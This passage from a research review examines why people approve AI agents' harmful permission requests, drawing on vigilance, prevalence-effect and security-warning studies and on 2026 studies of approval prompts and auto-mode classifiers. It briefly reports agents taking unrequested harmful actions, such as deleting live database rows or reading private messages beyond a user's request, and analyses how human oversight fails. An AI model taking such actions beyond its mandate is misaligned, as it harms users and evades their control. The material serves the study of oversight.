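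*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the prevalence effect to mind wandering. It analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. Some saw a T in 10% of the displays and others in 50%. After one in four searches, they were asked whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds were elsewhere. In most of the statistical comparisons, adding prevalence to a model that already included mind wandering did little to improve its predictions.

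Dewis and colleagues conclude only that mind wandering explains much of the effect, and even that may be too strong, because they measured mind wandering but did not manipulate it. Each participant also saw only one prevalence, and the models included a separate baseline accuracy for each person, which could absorb part of any effect of prevalence.

Researchers now disagree mainly about how much each cause contributes to the prevalence effect. A stricter criterion for reporting a target has the broadest support, and it appears even in tasks where people can't stop searching early or fall into a habitual keypress. Stopping early adds misses in cluttered pictures. Hasty keypresses account for many misses when the search is fast and the target obvious, but they can't explain why people fail to recognise a rare target they are looking at. One large study supports a role for mind wandering, which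 still needs to be tested in an experiment that changes how much people's minds wander.

Telling people that the target is important doesn't remove the effect. Fleck and Mitroff told participants to imagine they were screening bags for danger, gave them the prevalence in advance and warned them not to answer "no" automatically. Participants who had no key for correcting their previous answer still missed 31% of the rare tools. Rewards can weaken the effect, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*.

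### When rarity makes people more suspicious

In other experiments, rarity has had the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began to call purplish dots blue, even when they were told that blue dots would definitely become rarer or were paid to keep their judgments consistent.

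The last of the seven studies is the closest to an approval prompt. Participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposals for scientific studies. After 96 proposals, the unethical ones became rarer for some participants. By the end, this group was rejecting ambiguous proposals that they would have allowed at the start, while participants who saw a steady share of unethical proposals did not change.

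One explanation is that people judge each case against others they have seen recently. If truly unethical proposals disappear, a doubtful one becomes the worst of the recent cases. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss a later experiment by Levari that supports this. Adding more extreme examples of the rare category kept the doubtful cases at the same relative position, and the category widened less or not at all. But Albrecht and Spektor also note that the effect has appeared in judgments of women's body size and not of men's, which comparison with recent cases can't explain by itself.

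Which of the two effects occurs seems to depend partly on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021, *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*) repeated the dot task, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. They told people in one condition whether each answer was right and gave no feedback in the other. Cox (2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*) made the same comparison for searches, with 106 people who received feedback and 98 who did not. The table adds two other tasks, which Lyu and colleagues and Caruso and colleagues describe.

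| Task | Targets become rare, with feedback | Targets become rare, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a dot is blue (Lyu and colleagues) | Fewer "blue" answers | More "blue" answers |
| Find a T among Ls (Cox) | More misses | More false alarms, no reliable change in misses |
| Match fingerprints (professional examiners) | More misses | No clear change |
| Spot a road hazard | More misses | No clear change |

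Lyu and colleagues think that people track how often they answer "yes" and, when they get feedback, their mistakes. Without feedback, people answer "yes" less often as targets become rare, may suspect that they have become too strict, and start to answer "yes" more readily. With feedback at low prevalence, they see that most of their mistakes are false alarms, because most cases are harmless, and they become stricter to avoid them. People who did the feedback condition first stayed strict when the feedback stopped.

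In Caruso and colleagues' pooled data, the criterion shift was about one standard deviation larger when people got feedback after every answer. They warn that laboratory studies may therefore overstate the prevalence effect in jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right. Fleck and Mitroff found more misses at low prevalence even without feedback, perhaps because they announced the prevalence before each set of searches. Dewis and colleagues also found more misses without feedback, and they describe no such announcement. People's beliefs about how common targets are may matter more than feedback itself, which is one source of those beliefs. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) adds that expectations people form from experience affect their searches differently from those they get from instructions.

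### How much of this applies to approval prompts

An approval prompt stays on the screen until the person answers it, so it resembles a mammogram more than the brief signals in vigilance experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction between medical image research and vigilance research. But the target in an approval prompt is vaguer than a gun in a bag and closer to the unethical proposals in the ethics board study, because harm depends on what the user wants.

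Early stopping probably matters less for a one-line command such as `npm test` than for a crowded picture. It could matter a great deal for a long script or several commands joined together, if someone recognises the first few words and approves the whole thing without reading the rest. None of these experiments tested this with text.

Feedback is the hardest condition to match. After an approval, the command runs and its output usually looks normal, so the user gets hundreds of confirmations that the agent's requests are harmless. A miss can look just as normal, whereas a laboratory participant with feedback is told about every miss. A refusal interrupts the work at once and rarely has a visible benefit. Regular users should therefore learn that harm is rare and refusing is a nuisance, which favors a stricter criterion for judging a request harmful and more misses. The growing suspicion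 that Levari and colleagues found is more plausible after a change that the user can't see, such as an update that makes the agent safer.

The biggest difference is that laboratory participants have to look at the picture, however briefly, while a person at an approval prompt can click without reading. The laboratory miss rates of 30% to 40% at a prevalence of 1% therefore include only people who looked. If a user reads half the prompts, chosen without regard to risk, and misses 40% of the harmful requests among those, the overall miss rate is 70%, with 50 percentage points from the unread half and 20 from the read half. Better evidence that cut misses among the prompts they read from 40% to 20% would lower the overall rate only to 60%. Reading every prompt with the original skill would lower it to 40%. The prevalence effect might then raise it again, because the 40% comes from searches in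 which targets were ten times as common as harmful requests are in the running example.

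## Decline with time and repetition

A reviewer who would refuse a harmful request in the morning may approve it in the afternoon, even though the base rate hasn't changed. People tend to call this fatigue, a word that covers two declines with different causes. The vigilance decrement is a fall in the detection of rare signals as time on a monitoring task passes. A guard who has watched a quiet monitor for two hours can suffer it without having seen a single alarm. Habituation is a weakening response to a recurring stimulus. Someone who closes the same pop-up five times a day for a month can become habituated to it, though each encounter lasts only a few seconds.

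### Long watches

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his laboratory version of the job, which he reported in 1948. Observers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a plain white background in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and reported its occasional double jumps. They caught about 85% of them in the first half-hour and roughly three quarters after that. Later experiments found a similar time course. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it happens in the first 15.

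Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. According to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, but a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on their answers reduced or removed the decline. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also greatly reduced it.

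Early studies counted detections and mostly ignored false alarms, so they couldn't distinguish a loss of sensitivity (d′) from a stricter criterion. In 1963 two papers used signal detection theory to separate the two, and they disagreed. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers kept the same d′ but became more reluctant to report a signal. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, whose observers watched for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found that d′ fell.

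Raja Parasuraman suggested in 1979 that both answers could be right for different tasks. In the studies published by then, d′ fell only when events arrived fast, at least one every 2.5 seconds or so, and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Parasuraman tested this with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Some listeners had to notice a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which they could do from that burst alone. Others had to notice a tone that was slightly louder than the rest, so they had to remember how loud the rest were. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and speed, a sign of a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only for listeners who judged loudness at the faster rate.

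A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found a broader loss of sensitivity. It compared the first and last periods of each watch across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. The table shows the average loss as Klein and Feltmate report it, in units of the variation within each study, with the number of conditions in brackets. Sensory tasks involve a physical difference such as brightness, and symbolic tasks involve letters or digits.

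| Task | Slow events | Fast events |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory, no memory needed | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Sensory, comparison from memory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Symbolic, no memory needed | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Symbolic, comparison from memory | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

Sensitivity fell in many conditions where Parasuraman's account predicts no loss. The speed of events still mattered for sensory comparisons from memory, where the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. Approval prompts are text and usually arrive slowly, but only four of the conditions in the table were slow and symbolic, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about approval prompts.

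### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity is an artefact of how few false alarms people make in these experiments. Suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 3 throughout a watch while the criterion rises from 2.5 to 3. The hit rate falls from 69% to 50%, and the true false alarm rate falls from 0.6% to 0.1%. If the observer sees 50 harmless events early in the watch and 50 late in it, they will probably make no false alarms in either period. A common correction counts zero false alarms as half of one, which makes the measured false alarm rate 1% in both periods. The calculated d′ then falls from 2.8 to 2.3, although the true d′ is still 3.

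To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. The other group also saw lures, which named creatures without four legs, as often as targets. When the researchers pooled all the non-targets, sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups. When they compared targets only with lures, people still became more reluctant to respond, but sensitivity held steady.

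Fraulini (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, objected to the argument on theoretical and methodological grounds. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false alarm rates can produce a spurious loss, but they think that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the literature and that nobody has shown that real losses never happen.

*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) uses a better method. It varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people report a signal at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, while a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. If people sometimes stop attending altogether, they miss even the strongest signals, so the top of the curve drops below 100%. These moments are called lapses, and they include approving a prompt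 without reading it.

The distinction affects which harmful requests get through. Suppose a reviewer's criterion is 2 on an evidence scale where a blatant request, such as deleting the user's home folder, averages 5 and an ambiguous one, such as deleting branches on a shared server, averages 2.

| | Refuses the blatant request | Refuses the ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewer | 99.9% | 50% |
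| Criterion rises to 2.5 | 99.4% | 31% |
| Reviewer approves one prompt in five unread | 80% | 40% |

A user who adopts a stricter criterion for rejecting actions misses more of the ambiguous harmful ones but few more of the blatant ones, whereas lapses of attention make the user miss the same proportion of both. When a user approves a blatantly harmful action, a lapse is therefore the more likely cause.

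McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a visual task done by 99 young adults and found a stricter response criterion, more lapses and lower sensitivity in the last block. Later work has confirmed the first two changes. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate* reanalysed data from 553 people and identified a stricter criterion and more lapses as the general causes of the decline. Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the original experiment online and found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion and only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, attributed most of the decline to the same two causes. *Deconstructing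 the Vigilance Decrement* found no change in sensitivity, but people who lapsed became less likely to guess "signal".

These tasks all involved spotting small visual differences. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley tested something closer to reading. People saw four three-digit numbers for a second and a half and judged whether they came from a set with a higher average. One display in five was a signal. Between the first and last four minutes, lapses became more common and guesses were more often negative. But people also got better at estimating the average, and these changes partly cancelled out, so the hit and false alarm rates barely changed.

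### Exhaustion, wandering attention and expectation

*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* divides explanations of the decrement into two main types. In the first, resource depletion, monitoring is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity. In the second, which Gyles and colleagues call resource control, capacity stays the same but a growing share of it goes to thoughts unrelated to the task, either because people lose control of their attention or because they choose to direct it elsewhere.

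If monitoring drains capacity, detection should fall faster on harder tasks, but if attention wanders, it should fall faster on easy tasks, which leave more room for daydreaming. In 1984 Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. When the signal was a pair that differed by no more than one, detection fell over time. When the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, detection rose. That result supports the wandering-attention account, but other researchers failed to reproduce it, and the 1995 meta-analysis suggested that it occurs only under very particular conditions.

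The effect of Mackworth's telephone call is also easier to explain if the call brought back wandering attention, since a short conversation seems unlikely to restore an exhausted capacity. But if people were choosing to think about something else, urging them to concentrate should have helped, and it didn't. Breaks don't always restore sensitivity to its starting level either. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* tested about 30 people in three ten-minute blocks, gave them a break and then tested them for a fourth. Their sensitivity after the break was still lower than in the first block. Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation will cover every case and that several causes often operate together.

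Part of the decline may come from people learning how rare signals are rather than from failing attention. Craig (1978) reanalysed 30 published studies and found that people began the watch by reporting more signals than there were, then reduced their reports towards the true number. On this account, much of the shift to a stricter criterion comes from that learning. Someone who started using an agent with exaggerated fears about it would likewise refuse fewer actions over the first weeks. An observer could mistake this for fatigue, although the user's beliefs about the base rate were becoming more accurate.

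### Habituation to security warnings

Habituation appears in brain scans as a weaker response each time an image reappears, which neuroscientists call repetition suppression. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) studied this effect with computer warnings in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling after that. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

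In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied habituation over longer periods. In their first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner at the same time of day on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest were polymorphic, meaning that their appearance changed, for example by turning red, gaining a symbol or jiggling as they appeared.

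People looked at fewer points on the images as the week went on, from an average of 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. Attention fell more slowly for the polymorphic warnings. People who looked less did not necessarily decide worse, because someone who already knows a warning can recognise it at a glance.

The second experiment measured decisions over three weeks, as 102 students chose, installed and ranked apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app could do. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and had tested them on the list. The students saw about five warnings each weekday, roughly a third of them for forbidden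 apps.

| | Forbidden apps refused at the start | Forbidden apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Warning kept changing its appearance | 87% | 76% |

The miss rate for the unchanging warning rose from 13% to 45% after about 70 warnings. A break of a day or more helped. In the researchers' statistical model, the break offset about 29 warnings' worth of decline at the first warning afterward, though this estimate is imprecise. The changing warnings slowed the decline but did not make the recovery larger.

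Habituation may not explain the whole decline. The forbidden apps were harmless, so a student who installed one saw no harm and had less reason to refuse the next. But this learning can't explain the gap between the two groups, because the study assigned the warning designs at random. The results cover only the forbidden apps, so they give no false alarm rate and can't show whether the changing warnings improved sensitivity or only lowered the criterion.

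People who are habituated to a dialog can miss a change in its contents. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, summarised by Vance and colleagues, people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. According to *When information security depends on font size*, habituation can also spread to warnings that a person has never seen, if they resemble familiar notifications. Someone's first approval prompt may therefore get less attention than something new normally would, because it looks like the many dialogs they have already dismissed.

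Phone permissions are a closer match to approval prompts, because they ask the user to allow something. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, watched people install apps on their own phones when Android listed an app's permissions just before installation. Of 24 people, 4 looked at the list, 10 knew about it but didn't look, and 10 didn't know it existed. In a separate survey of 308 users, 17.5% said they had looked the last time they installed an app. Three of the 10 who knew about the list but didn't look said they had stopped reading it. One had gradually stopped worrying about access to the phone's location because so many apps asked for it. That could be habituation or a reasonable conclusion that the request was normal.

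### Warnings that people heed

Repeated warnings don't always lose their effect. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed about 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users in the spring and early summer of 2013, and found that people were far from ignoring browser warnings completely. Some of the warnings were about websites that spread malicious software or steal passwords. Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser couldn't confirm a website's identity. The table shows how often people went on to the website anyway.

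| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7% | 23% |
| Phishing | 9% | 18% |
| SSL | 33% | 70% |

The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, while badly configured but harmless websites often triggered SSL warnings. So people mostly obeyed the reliable warnings, as the experiments on alarm reliability would predict. Reliability can't be the whole explanation, though, because Firefox and Chrome users responded very differently to SSL warnings. One reason may be that Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a website, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. A person who obeyed the warning at one faulty website but visited another nine times would ignore one warning out of two in Firefox and nine out of ten in Chrome.

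Chrome users also treated different SSL errors differently:

| Error | Share of SSL warnings | Users who continued | Time in which users clicked through about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised issuer of the site's certificate | 56% | 82% | 1.7 seconds |
| Certificate for a different website | 25% | 63% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired certificate | 18% | 57% | 2.7 seconds |

Users dismissed the most common errors fastest and most often, which Akhawe and Felt see as a sign of warning fatigue. Another possible explanation is that some errors are more surprising than others. A website whose certificate has an unrecognised issuer triggers the warning every time, so regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate can appear on a website that worked the day before. At least some people were reading, since about a fifth of Firefox users who reached the final step of accepting a faulty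 website unticked a box that would have made the exception permanent.

Technical skill didn't make people more careful. Firefox users on Linux, who are probably more technical on average, ignored 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, though Linux offers no special protection against phishing. Users of coding agents are probably more like the Linux group, and may be just as confident that they can handle whatever the warning is about.

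### How well each decline fits approval prompts

Unlike Mackworth's double jump, an approval prompt stays on screen until the user answers it. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline with time when signals stay visible. If the running example's 1,000 prompts are spread over a 40-hour week, one arrives every 2.4 minutes, a rate nearly 60 times lower than the one at which Parasuraman expected sensitivity to fall. The user's own work between prompts also interrupts the watch, as Mackworth's telephone call did.

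The other half of Parasuraman's condition does apply when a prompt shows a command without the original instruction, because the user has to compare the command with a memory of what they asked for, which may be an hour old. Some ways of supervising agents are also more like a radar watch. A person who turns off prompts and watches the agent's actions scroll past has to notice a brief signal in a stream they don't control. Someone who returns from lunch to 50 waiting prompts and answers one a second also faces a fast stream, though they can slow down whenever they like.

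Habituation fits ordinary prompts better. The box looks the same every time, the usual answer is one keypress, and each approval is so quick that the user hardly registers it. In the app store experiment, 70 warnings over three weeks tripled the miss rate, and a coding agent can produce that many prompts in a few hours. The experiment's model predicts that people would refuse only about 4% of forbidden apps after 200 warnings, but this assumes that the decline continues at the same pace, which an experiment that stopped at around 70 can't show.

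Approval prompts vary more than most warnings because each shows a different command. That should slow habituation if the user reads the command, but Bravo-Lillo's result suggests that many people respond to a dialog box without noticing its contents. People are also less likely to see a prompt for a routine test run as a warning. Only records of real sessions can show whether users read less as an agent session goes on.

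One second is only enough time to read a short, familiar command. An answer that fast is good evidence that the user didn't read the request, but it doesn't show why.

### Four explanations of an unread approval

If a log shows that a user approved a harmful request within a second, there are four possible explanations. The user may have judged, correctly or not, that the expected loss was too low to justify reading the request, which is rational neglect. The user may have glanced at the command and found it slightly odd, but not odd enough to refuse given how rare harm is, which is a criterion shift. In that case the prompt wasn't strictly unread, but the log can't show the difference. The user's attention may have lapsed after a long stretch of supervision, or the user may have seen the same box so often that it no longer drew their attention.

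The explanations predict different responses to change. A new colour that carries no information is the best test for habituation, because it gives users no reason to change a deliberate policy or a criterion. In a long watch, it should help only briefly, as any interruption would. A night's sleep is a less clear way to separate habituation and the vigilance decrement from rational neglect and a change in criterion, because a rested user may also find reading easier and so have more reason to do it. Raising the stakes tests rational neglect only if the user bears the loss and knows about it.

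The false alarm rate also helps distinguish the explanations. A user who never reads prompts never refuses a harmless request, so even an occasional false alarm shows that the user reads some prompts, though not which ones. The table treats each explanation as if it acted alone, but they can occur together. A user may deliberately neglect test runs, read deletions with a strict criterion and become habituated to both.

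| Change | Rational neglect | Criterion shift | Vigilance decrement | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | Starts reading once the expected loss passes the threshold | Refuses more requests, harmful and harmless, but probably too few | Little effect, as when Mackworth urged people to concentrate | No effect if the prompt looks the same |
| Rest | No effect | Little effect if the user has learned that harm is rare | Large recovery, though not always complete | Partial recovery |
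| New appearance, same information | No effect | No effect | Brief recovery at most | Recovery, which lasts longer if the appearance keeps changing |
| Harmful requests become more common | Starts reading after noticing the change | Refuses more requests after noticing the change, but probably too few | Smaller decline over the session | No direct effect |
| False alarm rate | Zero among neglected prompts | Low but above zero, and falling along with hits | Falls during the session | Falls towards zero as the prompt recurs |

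## What studies of agent approvals have found

When a user approves a harmful request within a second, they may have chosen not to check it, required strong evidence before refusing, lost concentration or clicked out of habit. Most of the evidence on these explanations comes from studies of X-ray images, browser warnings and simulated control rooms. In 2026, several teams studied people supervising AI agents, and some of their results help distinguish these explanations.

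### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the study closest to the running example in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic describes as developers in its chart of the results, to do coding work in an environment that existed only for the study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was watching. Once in each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

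Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a hit rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). Auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reported how often testers and the classifier disagreed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Testers refused 143 commands in all, so both stopped 143 − 6 = 137. Subtracting 800 from the classifier's 937 blocked commands gives the same number. That leaves 110 commands that neither stopped.

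| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed instead of 6, so some commands were evidently harder for both. Blocking every command that either refused would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than the classifier stopped alone.

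The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

Testers' refusal rate fell steeply within sessions, but this explains little of the overall miss rate. If every tester had kept refusing at the early rate, the hit rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. The decline therefore accounts for at most three or four of the 86 percentage points of misses, and the rest were there from the start. Testers may already have had a habit of clicking through similar prompts, since many developers see them every day. They may also have judged that reading the prompts was not worth the effort.

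The testers had good reason to judge so, because the code was not theirs, the environment was disposable and their job was to finish a coding task. In the reading threshold, a tester's loss *L* from a miss was close to zero, apart from the risk of looking careless to whoever was evaluating them. The students in the app store experiment had no more to lose and still refused 87% of forbidden apps at the start, but their instructions had made refusing part of the task.

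Habituation fits the fall from 17% to 5% well, because Anthropic measured the fall by the number of earlier prompts. But a tester who had seen 50 harmless prompts also had more reason to think harm was rare, so rational neglect and a stricter criterion would predict a fall too. The vigilance decrement is a less likely explanation, because the prompts waited for an answer and the testers had other work between them. Time on task could still have contributed, since the published figures don't separate the number of prompts from the minutes worked.

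Part of the fall may also come from differences between testers. Anthropic did not say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, or whether it assigned session lengths at random. Someone who approves each prompt in a second gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads each for 20 seconds. If testers chose their own session lengths, those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved fastest from the start.

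Anthropic sells Claude Code and used this result to justify replacing human approval with its own classifier, and its announcement did not include the list of commands. The other weaknesses could bias the result in either direction. People working on their own projects have more to lose than the testers did, so they may read more. But real harmful requests are often subtler than a clearly dangerous command. For instance, more people would probably approve the request to delete branches on a shared server.

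Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people with unusual or risky tasks may prefer manual approval. The shares also depend on what the pipeline flagged, so they don't measure how common such harm is in all sessions.

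### A rough estimate of sensitivity

Anthropic published no false alarm rate for the testers, so estimating their d′ means borrowing one. The nearest substitute is the 3% of prompts that ordinary Claude Code users refuse, nearly all of them presumably harmless. That gives

d′ = *z*(0.136) − *z*(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78.

The answer depends heavily on the borrowed number.

| Assumed false alarm rate | d′ |
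|---|---|
| 7%, the refusal rate Anthropic reported in March | 0.4 |
| 3%, the rate it reported in August | 0.8 |
| 1% | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 |

Ordinary users refuse harmless requests partly because they want the work done another way. The testers had less reason to care how the code turned out, so their false alarm rate may have been well under 3% and their d′ higher than 0.8.

A more basic problem is that the formula assumes every tester looked at the evidence. Suppose that only 15% of testers read the prompt, that 90% of those refused, and that everyone else approved without reading. The overall hit rate would be 13.5%, almost exactly what Anthropic found, but a single d′ would not describe either the readers, who judged very well, or the testers who never looked.

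The estimate is still useful for testing the idea that testers read the command and applied a strict criterion. If d′ was 0.8, a tester who saw the dangerous command beside a routine one would have picked out the dangerous one only 71% of the time, which is hard to believe of developers reading a clearly dangerous command. If d′ was a more plausible 4, a 13.6% hit rate would need a criterion of 5.1, and a reviewer that strict would refuse fewer than one harmless request in a million. Neither a d′ that low nor a criterion that strict is believable, so testers probably approved most of the missed commands without reading them.

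Two smaller studies did publish both error rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited Americans who don't work in software. In one condition, 34 participants chose whether to approve each of a simulated assistant's 18 actions during a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Twenty of the volunteers saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action.

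| Study | Share of requests that were harmful | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One in each session | 13.6% | 3% (borrowed) | 0.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% | 1.3 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% | 1.8 |

People refused a larger share of harmful requests in studies where such requests were common, as the prevalence effect predicts. But the studies also differ in their participants, tasks and prompts, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to rarity.

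The sensitivity figures are also hard to interpret. In two thirds of the unsafe requests in Hossain and colleagues' study, the danger lay in earlier steps. For example, an agent builds a file from invoice data that the user said must stay private, then asks to send it to an approved auditor. An ordinary prompt shows only the request to send the file, so a low d′ is partly due to what the prompt leaves out. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. This counted as a miss because nobody had asked for the call. Most participants evidently didn't mind it, so it hardly fits this report's definition of a harmful action. Excluding it raises the hit rate to 68% and d′ to about 2.0.

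In both studies, people who were probably reading the requests applied a strict criterion for refusing them. Participants given the ordinary prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 seconds per decision, close to the 20 seconds in the running example. They refused 45% of the unsafe requests, while a reviewer with the same sensitivity who counted both kinds of error equally would have refused about 74%. Yan's participants refused 60%, and the same calculation for them also gives about 74%. Neither group had any reason to think harm was rare, so people seem to start out expecting an agent's requests to be fine.

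### Why users reject plans but approve prompts

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task and ask the user to approve it before work starts. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people scrutinise other kinds of dialog more closely than permission prompts.

A general loss of alertness can't easily account for the gap, because the same people answer both kinds of request. Tiredness could still contribute if plans tend to come at the start of a session and prompts later on. The other three explanations all predict the contrast:

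- **Rational neglect.** Suppose reading a plan takes two minutes and a wrong plan wastes ten. If 39% of plans need changing, a careful reader saves almost four minutes per plan. In the running example, reading a prompt takes 20 seconds and saves 1.7.
- **Criterion shift.** Unwanted plans are common, so a sensible reviewer needs less evidence to reject one.
- **Habituation.** Plans are longer than prompts, appear less often and differ more from one another.

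According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information of any approval format, while the most common prompt, a raw command on one line, gives the least. Sensitivity should therefore be higher for plans than for raw commands, even if the user pays the same attention to both.

The contrast shows that attention depends on the kind of request, but not why. It is also weak evidence about harm, because people reject plans mainly to get the work done differently, and someone who never thought about security could still reject 39% of them.

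Other usage data point more clearly to deliberate choices. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had used bypass mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Some had written rules that allow any shell command, and a much larger group had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive. The share of users with hand-written rules for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Users have to decide to write a rule, so habituation alone can't explain one, though irritation with repeated identical prompts may well lead them to write it.

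### What practitioners say they do

Surveys can show whether people think they are choosing how closely to read requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests and let them pick more than one description of their behaviour. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Respondents reported taking more care when the risk seemed higher, with 76.6% checking more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request was unexpected. This roughly matches the reading threshold. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which is consistent with both habituation and growing confidence that requests are harmless.

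In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Overall, 64% gave one of these answers for at least one type. That total would have been close to 36% if the same people had been approving every type without close review, so different developers must be neglecting different types. This suggests selective neglect, or habituation to the requests each person sees most, more than general fatigue.

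Two results are harder to explain as rational neglect. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. People who use agents heavily may hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, which could injure people if they failed, also approved six of the seven action types without close review more often than other developers did.

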